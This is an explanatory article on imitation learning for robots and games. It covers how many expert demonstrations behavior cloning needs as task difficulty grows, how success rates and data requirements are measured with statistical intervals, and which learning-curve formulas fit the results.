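# How the Number of Demonstrations Needed in Imitation Learning Grows with Task Difficulty

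## Imitation learning and what it means to need data

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recorded examples of an expert doing it. Engineers have used it to steer cars, fly helicopters, play video games and control robot arms. It is useful because many tasks are easier to show than to specify. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give the example of robotic grasping, where a person can easily demonstrate a grasp but a formula that scores grasps correctly is hard to write. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, needs such a formula to reward the learner, which tries actions and shifts toward those that earned more. An imitation learner receives no reward and learns only from the expert's recorded examples.

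Somebody has to make the demonstrations, often by hand, so anyone starting on a new task wants to know how many they will need. That number depends on the task and on other factors.

### One task, step by step

In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulate a robot arm that must put a square peg into a square hole a few millimetres wider than the peg. Their expert is a script that has the exact position of every object and plans a smooth path to the hole. In many other laboratories, the expert is a person who steers the arm by remote control (teleoperation).

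A demonstration is a log of one run, with an observation and an action at every time step. In the peg task, the observation consists of two images with depth, one from a fixed camera and one from a wrist camera, plus the arm's joint angles and the gripper's position and orientation. The action is seven numbers: three for how far to move the gripper along each axis, three for how far to turn it about each axis, and one for the command to the fingers. The log doesn't include the reasons for these actions or mark the final alignment as the part that matters.

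Behavior cloning, the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning, cuts these logs into single steps and treats each step as a training example, with the observation as the input and the expert's action as the correct answer. From there it is ordinary supervised learning, the same kind of fitting that produces an image classifier. Given N demonstrations of H steps each, the training procedure looks for the policy π (the rule that turns observations into actions) with the smallest total mismatch:

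$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \ell\big(\pi(o_t^i),\, a_t^i\big)$$

Here o and a are the recorded observation and action at step t of demonstration i. The function ℓ measures how far the policy's choice is from the expert's. When there are only a few possible actions, ℓ can be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For policies that output probabilities, ℓ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. ACT (action chunking with transformers) and Diffusion Policy, two versions of behavior cloning common in robotics, both predict a short sequence of future actions at a time.

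After training, the experimenter puts the peg and the hole in new positions, lets the policy control the robot, and records whether the peg goes in. Each such trial is a rollout, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Xu and colleagues ran 100 rollouts per evaluation. They rejected an easier measure, the average gap between the policy's actions and the expert's, because it did not reliably track success. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, likewise treat the training objective as only a proxy for task success, and found that the success rate can vary considerably from one stage of training to the next.

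### Why close imitation can still fail

A policy's mistakes can compound during a rollout, unlike an image classifier's, because each action helps determine the next observation. Suppose the gripper drifts two millimetres to the left of every path in the demonstrations. The wrist camera now captures an image unlike any in the training data, so the next predicted action is less reliable, and the drift grows. The demonstrations may contain no correction to copy, since the expert was never in that position. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic account of this compounding error, including a worst case in which mistakes grow with the square of the task's length.

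*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ACT, describes a physical task in which two robot arms had to thread a velcro cable tie through its own loop in mid-air. An error of a few millimetres in the first grasp could grow to more than ten by the insertion. The policy lifted the tie in 92% of rollouts, caught its tail in 40% and threaded it in 20%.

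Other failures arise because human experts use memory, while most robot policies receive only the last frame or two. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) asked why policies do better when they carry out a run of predicted actions before taking in a new observation. The standard explanation was that this limits compounding error. That played a part, but in their experiments the expert's use of memory mattered much more. Cowling (2026) gives a clear example of the problem in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, where the recordings began with a few seconds in which the operator had not yet moved. Diffusion Policy, trained on these recordings, failed to start the arm in 106 of 110 rollouts, probably because it had learned to stay still at the starting position and nothing in a single frame showed that the wait was over.

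### Four things a data requirement depends on

The data requirement is the smallest number of demonstrations with which a given method reaches a stated success rate on a given task. Written as a function, it has four arguments:

$$N^{*}(\text{task},\ \text{target success rate},\ \text{learning method},\ \text{source of demonstrations})$$

The number of demonstrations a task needs depends on the demonstrator as well as the task. In *BabyAI*, Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) trained agents to follow instructions such as "go to the red ball" in a simulated grid of rooms. On a level where the agent walks to a red ball in a room with grey boxes, they estimated that reaching 99% success took between 8,400 and 12,400 demonstrations from a hand-written bot. When the demonstrations came from an agent that had learned the level by reinforcement learning, the same learner needed between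 1,500 and 2,100 to reach the same target. Their explanation is that the second expert's behavior was easier to copy because it had the same network architecture as the learner.

Changing the method can matter as much. In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) changed the network and how it encodes the grid. On a level with more varied distracting objects, the new design reached 99.3% success with 5,000 demonstrations, compared with 89.6% for the original. The original reached 93.1% with 10,000 and passed 99% only in the runs with 50,000. The same paper casts some doubt on the 2018 figure for the grey-box level, because the original design reached 99.5% on that level with 5,000 demonstrations. The earlier team had limited training time and interpolated between runs with a statistical model, so the "method" includes these procedural details too.

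The number of demonstrations needed depends on the target success rate. On a third level, where the agent must go to whichever object the instruction names, the original design reached 80% with 10,000 demonstrations and 95% with 50,000, but had still not reached 99% with 100,000.

These effects also appear outside grid worlds. Mandlekar and colleagues had a simulated arm fit a square nut over a rod, and sorted their human operators by skill. Plain behavior cloning succeeded 58.7% of the time when trained on 100 demonstrations from the two best operators, and 22.0% when trained on 100 from the two worst. More demonstrations did not make up for lower operator skill. Training on 300 from all six operators gave 52.7% success, while 200 from a single experienced operator gave 78.7%. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated test, in which two arms fit a peg into a socket, ACT trained on 50 demonstrations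 succeeded 32% of the time when a script produced them and 20% when a person did. Four older methods trained on the same data succeeded between 0% and 3% of the time.

The four arguments also interact. Cowling trained several policies on the same recordings of an arm putting a ball in a basket. They included π0.5, a large model pretrained on data from many robots, and ACT, which was trained from scratch. π0.5 reached 70% success with 25 demonstrations, while ACT needed somewhere between 50 and 100 to pass that level. But with 100 demonstrations ACT reached 93%, while π0.5 never got above 75%, even with 200. So π0.5 is the more data-efficient method if the target is 70%, but ACT is more efficient if the target is 90%. The crossing point is rough, because each figure is based on 40 rollouts and Cowling calls ACT's lead at 100 demonstrations borderline.

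Sometimes the function has no known value. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for flying robots that handle objects, reports Diffusion Policy's results with 10, 20, 40 and 80 demonstrations. Ten were enough to open a door 96.7% of the time. From 10 to 80 demonstrations, peg-in-hole success rose from 40% to 76.7%, while frame assembly stayed at zero. For a target of 90%, we know only that frame assembly needs more than 80 demonstrations, and possibly no number would be enough.

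### Measuring difficulty without counting data

If we call frame assembly harder because 80 demonstrations were not enough to learn it, we can't use its difficulty to explain why it needs more. "Harder tasks need more data" would then be true by definition, so no experiment could disprove it.

This circular reasoning is easy to fall into because the field has no accepted scale of difficulty. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) make the same complaint about reinforcement learning in *Policy Information Capacity*. There, a task's complexity is commonly measured by the amount of experience it requires. *ManiLadder* (2026) ranks robot tasks by their success rate under one fixed policy and training protocol. This is sensible for a benchmark because it puts very different tasks on one scale, but such a ranking cannot test whether difficulty increases the amount of data a task needs.

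Furuta and colleagues proposed a measure that requires no training. They run many random policies and calculate how much the choice of policy determines the reward. Where it determines a lot, a learner can use the reward to compare policies, so the task should be easy. The scores agreed fairly well with how reinforcement learning algorithms performed on standard benchmarks. Five years later, *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (2026) tested the idea on robot tasks whose order of difficulty was already known, and found that it could get the order wrong.

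In the absence of a general scale, experimenters fall back on particular ones. They choose a property of the task that they can set before any training, vary it, and try to keep the rest fixed. The main ones are these, with the peg as illustration:

| Kind of difficulty | How to measure it | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Number of distinct abilities the task calls for | Insert a peg already in the gripper | Find the peg, clear the hole, insert, close the lid |
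| Horizon | Number of decisions in one run | One peg | Ten pegs in a row |
| Precision | Clearance in millimetres | 10 mm | 4 mm |
| Range of conditions | Variety of positions, objects and places | One peg, one table | New pegs in new rooms |
| Generality of the instruction | How much the wording leaves open | "Put the red peg in the left hole" | "Assemble the kit" |

Precision is the easiest of the five to isolate. Xu and colleagues kept the learning algorithm fixed and changed only the clearance, so they could attribute the steep rise in required data to the clearance. But the difficulty of a given clearance also depends on the robot. The arms that Zhao and colleagues used are accurate to 5–8 mm, so a 4 mm gap is much harder for them than for a precise industrial robot.

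The other kinds of difficulty tend to rise together. BabyAI defines its levels by a list of thirteen competencies, such as ignoring distracting objects or unlocking doors. The simplest level requires one and the hardest requires all thirteen, but the average demonstration also lengthens from 5 steps to 84, so comparing those two levels cannot separate the effect of skills from that of horizon. The instructions vary as well, and on some levels the agent has to find a key and unlock a door that the instruction never mentions.

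### Demonstrations, steps and hours

Researchers count data in demonstrations, steps or time, and converting between these units can change a conclusion. The average demonstration on BabyAI's grey-box level lasts about 6 steps, so 10,000 of them contain some 58,000 steps. One of Cowling's demonstrations lasts 17 seconds and contains 514 steps, so about 113 of them contain as many steps as the 10,000 from BabyAI.

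Counting steps instead of demonstrations has problems too, even though behavior cloning trains on single steps. Neighbouring steps in one run are nearly identical, and Foster and colleagues point out that because of this dependence, longer demonstrations do not automatically make the policy's predictions more accurate. The count also depends on the recording rate, since one second of the same motion gives 30 steps on Cowling's arm and 50 on Zhao's. Some steps even make the policy worse. When Cowling cut the motionless openings out of the demonstrations, which removed 17% of the steps, Diffusion Policy went from 3 successes in 110 rollouts to 49 in 150.

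Hours are the closest measure of the effort needed to collect demonstrations, provided it is clear whether they count recording time or the operator's total time. Zhao and colleagues' 50 demonstrations per task amount to 10–20 minutes of recording but took 30–60 minutes to collect, because the operator had to reset the scene and sometimes made mistakes. For a humanoid robot that walks and handles objects, *OpenHLM* (2026) puts 40 demonstrations at about an hour and a half of a skilled operator's time.

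The gap between two sources of data can depend on whether the data is measured in demonstrations or in collection time. *FOMI* (2026) compares teleoperated demonstrations with ones that a person records without a robot. With 25 of each per task, the teleoperated data gave 70.5% success and the robot-free data 42.0%, a gap of 28.5 points. Robot-free collection is more than twice as fast, though, so half an hour yields either 25 teleoperated demonstrations or about 50 robot-free ones. With 50 robot-free demonstrations, success rose to 59.1%, which narrows the gap to about 11 points for the same collection time.

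Reinforcement learning is measured in episodes, each of which is one attempt by the learner itself. On the BabyAI level with varied distractors, a reinforcement learner needed 261,000 to 334,000 episodes to reach 99% success, while behavior cloning needed 50,000 to 62,000 bot demonstrations. These counts are not equivalent, because an episode takes computing time but no expert labor, and in BabyAI it gives a reward only if the agent completes the whole instruction, whereas a demonstration supplies an action to copy at every step. On harder tasks, the learner may never receive a reward. Mandlekar and colleagues wanted machine-made demonstrations for all their simulated tasks but got them for only the two easiest, because their reinforcement learning algorithm could not solve the others even after substantial tuning.

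## How a data requirement is measured

Measuring a data requirement takes more than one training run. If the target is 99% success and a policy trained on 10,000 demonstrations reaches 98%, we know that 10,000 were too few in that run, but not how many would have been enough. To estimate that number, a researcher trains a separate policy on each of several dataset sizes, estimates each policy's success rate from rollouts, fits a curve to the estimates and finds where it crosses the target. Each success rate estimate contains some error, so the crossing point needs an uncertainty interval.

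The data requirement is easier to measure in reinforcement learning, because the agent accumulates experience over a single run. In BabyAI, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues recorded how many episodes the agent needed to pass a 99% success rate, and repeated the run ten times. A behavior cloning policy learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, so testing a different number of demonstrations requires a new training run.

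### BabyAI's estimate, step by step

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues count a level as solved at 99% success. The thorough way to find the smallest sufficient dataset would be to train to full convergence on a dense grid of sizes. They judged this too expensive, and even their cheaper experiments took 20 to 50 GPUs two weeks. For each level, they went through five steps:

1. They trained three policies on one million demonstrations each, a practically unlimited supply. Every 100 or 400 batches they tested the policy on 512 new episodes, and they averaged ten consecutive tests to smooth out the noise. T is the average number of training steps the three runs needed before this smoothed success rate passed 99%.
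2. They chose a ladder of dataset sizes, each 2^0.2 times the one before. That is an increase of about 15%, so five steps double the data. The ladder ran from too few demonstrations to more than enough.
3. They trained one policy at each size for at most 2T steps and recorded the highest smoothed success rate it reached.
4. They dropped every result below 95%, so that the fit would concentrate on the region around the target.
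5. They fitted a Gaussian process to the remaining points and calculated from it where the curve was likely to cross 99%.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. It starts with a wide range of smooth curves, and each measurement makes the curves that pass close to it more probable. The result is a family of plausible curves, which lie close together near the measurements and spread apart in the gaps. In BabyAI the model is

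$$s(k) = 99 + \sigma_f\, f(\log_2 k) + \sigma_\epsilon\, \epsilon$$

where s(k) is the measured success rate in percent with k demonstrations, f is the unknown smooth curve and ε is random noise. The two σ terms set how far the curve can move and how large the noise is. The fitting procedure picks the values that make the measurements most probable, along with a third value for how quickly the curve can bend. The model does not require a power law or any other particular formula.

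Each plausible curve first reaches 99% success at some dataset size. For each size on a fine grid, the team calculated the probability that the curve first exceeds 99% there. The 99% credible interval is a range of sizes that contains 99% of this probability, a degree of confidence unrelated to the 99% success target. For the grey-box level, the interval is 8,400 to 12,400 demonstrations.

Each size has only one run, but the sizes are so close together that neighbouring runs almost repeat each other. Their scatter around the smooth curve therefore shows how noisy training is, which helps separate luck from the effect of the data. The interval leaves out errors from the procedure itself. The cap of 2T steps can only raise the estimate, because a policy that would have reached 99% later counts as falling short. Recording the highest success rate lowers the estimate.

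### How many rollouts a success rate needs

Each smoothed success rate in BabyAI is computed from 5,120 simulated episodes. Tests on real robots are much smaller. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu et al., 2024) studied how well policies generalize to new rooms and objects, and tested each policy in 40 trials.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 36 of 40 rollouts. Its measured success rate is 90%, but a policy with a true rate of 80% or 95% could easily have produced the same count. The usual way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, writes out as

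$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the measured rate, n is the number of rollouts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.9 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 77% to 96%. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable near 0% and 100%. After 40 successes in 40 rollouts, it gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the policy never fails. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends the Wilson interval or an exact calculation in such cases, and shows that 20 successes in 20 trials establish only that the success rate is above 83.2%.

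Some robotics groups use a Bayesian version instead. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) initially treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so s successes in n rollouts give the distribution Beta(s+1, n−s+1). For 36 out of 40, the middle 95% of this distribution also runs from about 77% to 96%, so the choice of method matters little here.

High success targets take many rollouts to verify. If a policy's true success rate is 99%, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Showing at least 99% success with 95% confidence therefore takes 299 rollouts without a failure, or 473 if there is one failure. Even a policy with a true rate of 99.9% would get through 299 rollouts without a failure only about 74% of the time. On a robot with a 30-second limit per rollout, 299 rollouts can take two and a half hours, not including time to reset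 the scene. Comparing several dataset sizes multiplies that time by the number of policies tested. A 99% target is therefore more practical in a grid world than in a robot laboratory.

Recent work on robot evaluation recommends more rollouts than most studies run. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, used 10 rollouts per task, which leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way for a policy that succeeds half the time. It therefore reports only totals over all tasks, and recommends at least 100 rollouts for conclusions about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, also gives about 100 as the number needed for a margin of ten points. Comparing two policies can take fewer rollouts of each. If both start from the same positions, the survey calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference. *Beyond Binary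 Success* (2026) reduces the number further with sequential tests, which let the experimenter stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, and with measures that capture more than success or failure.

Lin and colleagues gave partial credit, scoring each stage of a task from 0 to 3, because they found success rates too coarse to distinguish their policies. Their pouring policy scored 0.922 out of 1 and succeeded in 85% of trials, while their policy for unplugging a charger scored 0.887 and succeeded in 90%. Ranking tasks by the data needed to score 0.9 could therefore give a different order from ranking them by the data needed for 90% success.

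All these formulas assume that the rollouts are independent, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may not be, because they share a setup or an operator. The 40 pouring trials came from eight rooms with five trials each, and success ranged from 40% in one room to 100% in four others. For predicting how the policy will do in a new room, the effective sample size is closer to eight than to forty. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's true performance as an average over a stated distribution of environments. A confidence interval has no clear meaning unless that distribution is stated. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to report the test conditions and how the policy failed, as well as the statistics.

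### From success rates to a number of demonstrations

A modest error in the success rate can become a very large one in the data requirement. Suppose the failure rate follows a power law, b × N^(−a). Setting it equal to the target failure rate f* and solving for N gives

$$N^{*} = \left(\frac{b}{f^{*}}\right)^{1/a}$$

If the measured failure rates are all too high by some factor, the estimated requirement is too high by that factor raised to the power 1/a. When the exponent a is 0.25, overstating the failure rates by 20% multiplies the estimate by 1.2^4, or about 2.07. Xu and colleagues fitted exponents from 0.72 down to 0.06 to their precision tasks. At 0.72, the same 20% error raises the estimate by 29%, and at 0.06 it raises it about twentyfold.

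The next table applies this to a policy that succeeds in 90% of its rollouts. It shows how much the data requirement would differ between the two ends of the Wilson interval for the true failure rate, assuming that the exponent is known and that this one measurement fixes the height of the curve.

| Rollouts | 95% interval for the success rate | Spread with exponent 0.5 | Spread with exponent 0.25 |
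|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60–98% | 510-fold | 260,000-fold |
| 40 | 77–96% | 34-fold | 1,150-fold |
| 100 | 83–94% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 300 | 86–93% | 3.8-fold | 15-fold |
| 1,000 | 88–92% | 2.1-fold | 4.4-fold |

Fitting a curve to results at several dataset sizes is more accurate than this because some of the errors cancel, although the exponent then becomes uncertain too. Precise measurement also takes more rollouts as policies improve, because failures become rare. Measuring a failure rate of 10% to within a fifth of its value takes about 860 rollouts, and measuring a rate of 1% to the same relative precision takes about 9,500.

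The type of curve matters most when the target lies outside the measured range. BabyAI's Gaussian process makes few assumptions about shape, but it needs runs on both sides of the target. A power law can be extended to any target, and Xu and colleagues used theirs to interpolate some requirements and extrapolate others. Lin and colleagues fitted a line to results from between 1 and 32 combinations of room and object, then extended it to predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations. They recognised that some failures may remain however much data is used, but they thought six points per curve were too few to justify fitting a third parameter for that floor. If there is a floor above the target failure rate, no amount of data will meet the target, but the fitted line will still give a finite requirement.

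### Choices that move the curve

Researchers usually test a policy several times during training and must choose which result to report. Xu and colleagues averaged the three highest success rates from each run. This average is steadier than the single highest rate, but it still favours lucky evaluations. Suppose a policy's true success rate stays at 80% over 20 evaluations of 100 rollouts each. The measured rates will typically vary by about four points either way, and the best three will average about 86%. The measured failure rate is then 14% instead of 20%, and with an exponent of 0.25, the estimated data requirement is about a quarter of the true one. Xu and colleagues calculated Wilson intervals as if the three evaluations were 300 ordinary rollouts, so the intervals do not reflect this bias. Testing the chosen checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) on new rollouts would remove the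 bias. Lin and colleagues avoided the problem by always testing the final checkpoint.

Training also introduces luck, because it starts from random values and takes the data in random order. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), Cowling reports on four copies of SmolVLA, a small pretrained policy, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. The copies started the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. Across dataset sizes, the success rates of such copies differed by more than chance in the rollouts would explain. A confidence interval based on one copy's rollouts is therefore little help in predicting how another copy will perform. Xu and colleagues trained only one policy per point, because each run took about 20 hours on an A100 GPU. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that The Colosseum, a well-known benchmark, also used one training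 seed per method.

Larger datasets need more training steps. Cowling found that ten times more training steps reduced Diffusion Policy's error on unseen demonstrations by 2% when it learned from 12 demonstrations and by 29% when it learned from 200. With 100 or more, it was still improving when training stopped. Giving every policy the same number of steps can make larger datasets look less useful than they are, so that the curve of performance against dataset size flattens too early. Lin and colleagues therefore gave their largest dataset 500,000 steps and their smallest 53,000, although the largest still got fewer passes through its data (75 against 800). They also built each larger dataset by adding to the smaller ones, so that a different selection of demonstrations could not explain a difference in results.

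Even the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, can shift a curve. Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, trained policies to copy expert programs in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game. They kept the learning rate constant so that they could use snapshots of one run in place of several shorter runs. Larger NetHack agents that they later trained with a falling learning rate scored somewhat higher than they had predicted from the curve, and they suggest the schedule as a possible reason.

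A model that is too small can produce a plateau that looks like a limit of the data. On the pouring task, Lin and colleagues kept the demonstrations the same and changed the size of the network that processes the images. The score rose from 0.66 with the small version to 0.81 and then 0.90 with the largest, but enlarging the part that generates the actions did not help. On BabyAI's hardest level, Hui and colleagues raised success from 77% to 90.4% with three minor changes to the network. In the game study, Tuyls and colleagues trained up to 12 model sizes and used the best one at each computing budget. This is the safest approach, but few robotics groups could test that many policies.

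### Whether a cheaper measurement can replace rollouts

Rollouts take a lot of time on a robot, so researchers have looked for a substitute. One option is to set some demonstrations aside, show the trained policy their observations, and measure how far its actions are from the expert's. This takes minutes and needs no robot. Robot studies have mostly found that this error doesn't reliably predict performance, while the game study found a close link between the two.

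Cowling compared the errors of 82 trained policies on 25 held-out demonstrations with their success in 930 rollouts on a real arm. For ACT, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a higher success rate. But both improve with more data, and the number of demonstrations alone would have produced a correlation of about −0.89. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, a lower error did not predict a higher success rate.

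Across types of policy, the ranking by error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success rate. The version of Diffusion Policy that hardly ever started the arm had the lowest error in the study. Error on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the operator always moves eventually, and a policy that stays still matches the operator perfectly until then. Part of the reversal comes from how Cowling measured error. The number of future steps scored ranged from 24 to 100 depending on the policy, and errors grow with distance into the future. SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly because both use 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were nearly equal, and so were their success rates once the arm had started moving (71% and 73%). Over all rollouts, however, SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%.

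Averaging error over the whole demonstration can also hide mistakes at the moments that most affect success. A person may carry a bottle across a table along many equally good paths, and a policy that chooses a different one gets a large error, while a tiny error during the grasp can ruin the attempt. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, had an AI agent watch the videos and mark the critical segments. They then counted errors only in those segments, adjusting for timing and for how the robot executes its actions. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87.

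Huang and colleagues' result for dataset size bears most directly on data requirements, because a learning curve also compares policies trained on different amounts of data. Among five policies trained on 20% to 100% of the data, the ordinary error had a correlation of +0.90 with success, so it ranked them almost backwards. The new measure had a correlation of −0.70, though five policies is a small sample. The new measure did poorly on some real tasks where different people had recorded the training and test demonstrations, and Huang and colleagues consider it less suitable for long tasks that depend on planning or memory.

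Tuyls and colleagues found that a lower loss on held-out play went with a higher score in every game they tried. They averaged scores over 100 rollouts in Atari and at least 500 in NetHack, so noise is unlikely to explain the pattern. However, they compared the best model at each computing budget, and the budgets ranged over a factor of 50,000. Loss and score both improve over such a range, much as error and success did across Cowling's dataset sizes. It is harder to use loss to compare two policies of similar quality, or two different kinds of policy, and the robot studies found the most trouble with those comparisons.

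Games and robot tasks also differ in how mistakes affect the score. A game score adds up over many decisions, so slightly better choices throughout should raise it slightly, whereas one bad grasp can end a robot's attempt. Tuyls and colleagues deliberately chose games with frequent rewards, and write that there is no general reason to expect game scores to improve smoothly. Robot tasks can also show a close link between error and score. In the pouring task, Lin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.98 when they varied rooms and objects together, but only −0.73 when they varied objects alone. A less resource-intensive way of adapting the image network gave a lower error than full training (0.0049 against 0.006) but a much worse score (0.72 against 0.90). In the end, they used the error mainly to catch policies with obvious faults.

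Even a proxy that ranked policies perfectly would not give a data requirement, because the target is a success rate and researchers would still need rollouts to find out which error corresponds to 90% success. A proxy can help check whether each policy on the ladder has trained for long enough. Cowling recommends using the error of the policy's final actions for this, and warns against using the training loss. Diffusion Policy learns by restoring expert actions corrupted with noise, and its loss measures the error in this restoration at every noise level, although the robot executes only the final result. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose to between 3.5 and 5.1 times its starting value, while the error of the final actions fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended each of these training runs a tenth of the way through.

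## How success rises with the number of demonstrations

Extending a learning curve to a higher success rate requires a formula for its shape. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review of machine learning as a whole, lists fourteen formulas that researchers have tried. Four shapes matter most for imitation learning. In the table, f and s are the failure and success rates with N demonstrations, and a star marks the target.

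| Shape | Formula | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | f = b × N^(−a) | (b / f\*)^(1/a) |
| Power law with a floor | f = c + b × N^(−a) | (b / (f\* − c))^(1/a), if f\* is above c |
| Straight line in log N | s = m + k × log₂ N | 2^((s\* − m)/k) |
| Power law with a break | One exponent up to about N = d, another beyond it | Depends on which side of the break the target lies |

### What each formula implies

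If the failure rate falls as a power law in the number of demonstrations, with exponent a, halving it always takes 2^(1/a) times as many demonstrations. Small differences in a therefore make large differences in the number of demonstrations needed.

| Exponent a | Data needed to halve failures | Data needed to go from 90% to 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 100 times as much |
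| 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

If a policy reaches 90% success with 50 demonstrations and the exponent is 0.5, it needs 5,000 demonstrations to reach 99%, which a well-staffed laboratory could collect. If the exponent is 0.25, it needs 500,000.

With a floor, the last reductions in failure rate take even more demonstrations. With b = 2, a = 0.5 and a floor of 5%, reaching a failure rate of 10% takes 1,600 demonstrations, reaching 6% takes 40,000, and no number is enough to reach 5%. Without the floor, the same formula gives 400, about 1,100 and 1,600.

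In the logarithmic form, every doubling of the data adds the same number of percentage points. Success cannot exceed 100%, so this cannot continue forever, and *The Shape of Learning Curves* treats the form as suspect for that reason. Over a short range, though, it can be hard to tell from a power law. Suppose a policy succeeds 50% of the time with 50 demonstrations and its failure rate follows a power law with exponent 0.25, so that it succeeds 75% of the time with 800. A logarithmic line through those two points stays within about two percentage points of the power law between them, a gap too small to detect with 100 rollouts per policy. But the line reaches 95% success at about 7,400 demonstrations, while the power law reaches it at 500,000.

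The fourth shape allows the exponent to change. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) joins power-law segments smoothly. With one break, the formula is

$$f(N) = c + b\,N^{-a_0}\left(1 + (N/d)^{1/w}\right)^{-a_1 w}$$

The exponent is a₀ well below the break at d and a₀ + a₁ well above it, and w sets how gradual the change is. If a₀ is zero, the curve starts flat and falls later. A flat stretch can therefore mean either that learning has finished or that it has not yet begun, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out. The zero success on AM-Bench's frame assembly could be the start of such a curve, but the four dataset sizes tested there are too few to tell, because the formula has six unknowns.

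The evidence for power laws is weaker than their popularity suggests. *The Shape of Learning Curves* found that a power law with a floor often fits well, but that many deep learning studies never compared it with an alternative. In one study of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential curve with a floor fitted best in 64 cases and a power law with a floor in 13. With an exponential, each halving of the error above the floor adds a fixed number of examples instead of multiplying the total, so high targets require far fewer examples.

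Imitation studies seldom make such comparisons either. One exception is *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), which compares four formulas on two robot tasks, throwing away rubbish and fetching drinks, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises additional parameters. The paper favours a bounded formula over a pure power law, although all four show diminishing returns. The formulas are functions of the number of different objects in training, from 1 to 16, so the result does not show which one fits best when the number of demonstrations varies.

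### Behavior cloning in Atari and NetHack

Tuyls and colleagues measured how well policies play as the network and the data grow. Their experts were programs, so data was plentiful. For each of eight Atari games, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning and recorded about a billion steps of its play. For NetHack, they used AutoAscend, a program that plays by hand-written rules, and extended an existing dataset from 3 billion steps to about 55 billion. Their policies had between 1,000 and 5 million parameters in Atari, and between 200,000 and 200 million in NetHack.

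The team first fixed a computing budget and split it in different ways between model size and training samples. In NetHack, training a model with M parameters on D samples takes about 6 × M × D arithmetic operations, so at a fixed budget, doubling the model's size halves the number of samples. Loss is lowest at an intermediate size, because a very small model cannot represent the expert's behavior and a very large one is trained on too few samples. The team found this best size for budgets from 10^14 to 5 × 10^18 operations, then fitted power laws to the results.

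For NetHack, the best model size grew as the compute budget to the power 0.61, and the best number of samples as the budget to the power 0.39. Ten times the compute should therefore go into a model about 4.1 times as large and about 2.5 times as many samples. Choosing the split by game score instead of loss gave almost equal exponents, 0.51 and 0.49. The 95% intervals extend roughly 0.1 on either side.

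These exponents describe how to spend a computing budget and are different from the exponent a, which determines how much data is needed. Model size, training length and the amount of data all increase along the curve, so the study does not isolate the effect of data. A team with 100 demonstrations and a fixed network can't use the curve to predict how much another 100 would help.

Score followed a related formula, with C for the computing budget:

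$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{a_R\,C^{-g} + b_R}$$

As C grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks and the score approaches a ceiling of 1/b_R. In Atari, this ceiling matched the expert's average score. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the published data points and found a correlation between loss and score stronger than −0.94 in every game examined.

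Tuyls and colleagues then tested whether their formulas could predict larger runs. They calculated that with 40 billion samples, a model would reach the lowest loss at 138 million parameters and the best score at 32 million. With 55 billion samples, the best score would come at 45 million parameters. When they trained all three models, the loss matched the forecast almost perfectly, and both scores were somewhat higher than predicted. These runs tested the formulas beyond the fitted data, but not far beyond it. By the formula 6 × M × D, they used about 7, 1.5 and 3 times the largest compute budget in the fit. For a much longer extrapolation, to human-level play by reinforcement learning, the team's two fitting methods gave estimates of the experience required that differed about fourteenfold (13.2 trillion steps against 0.93 trillion).

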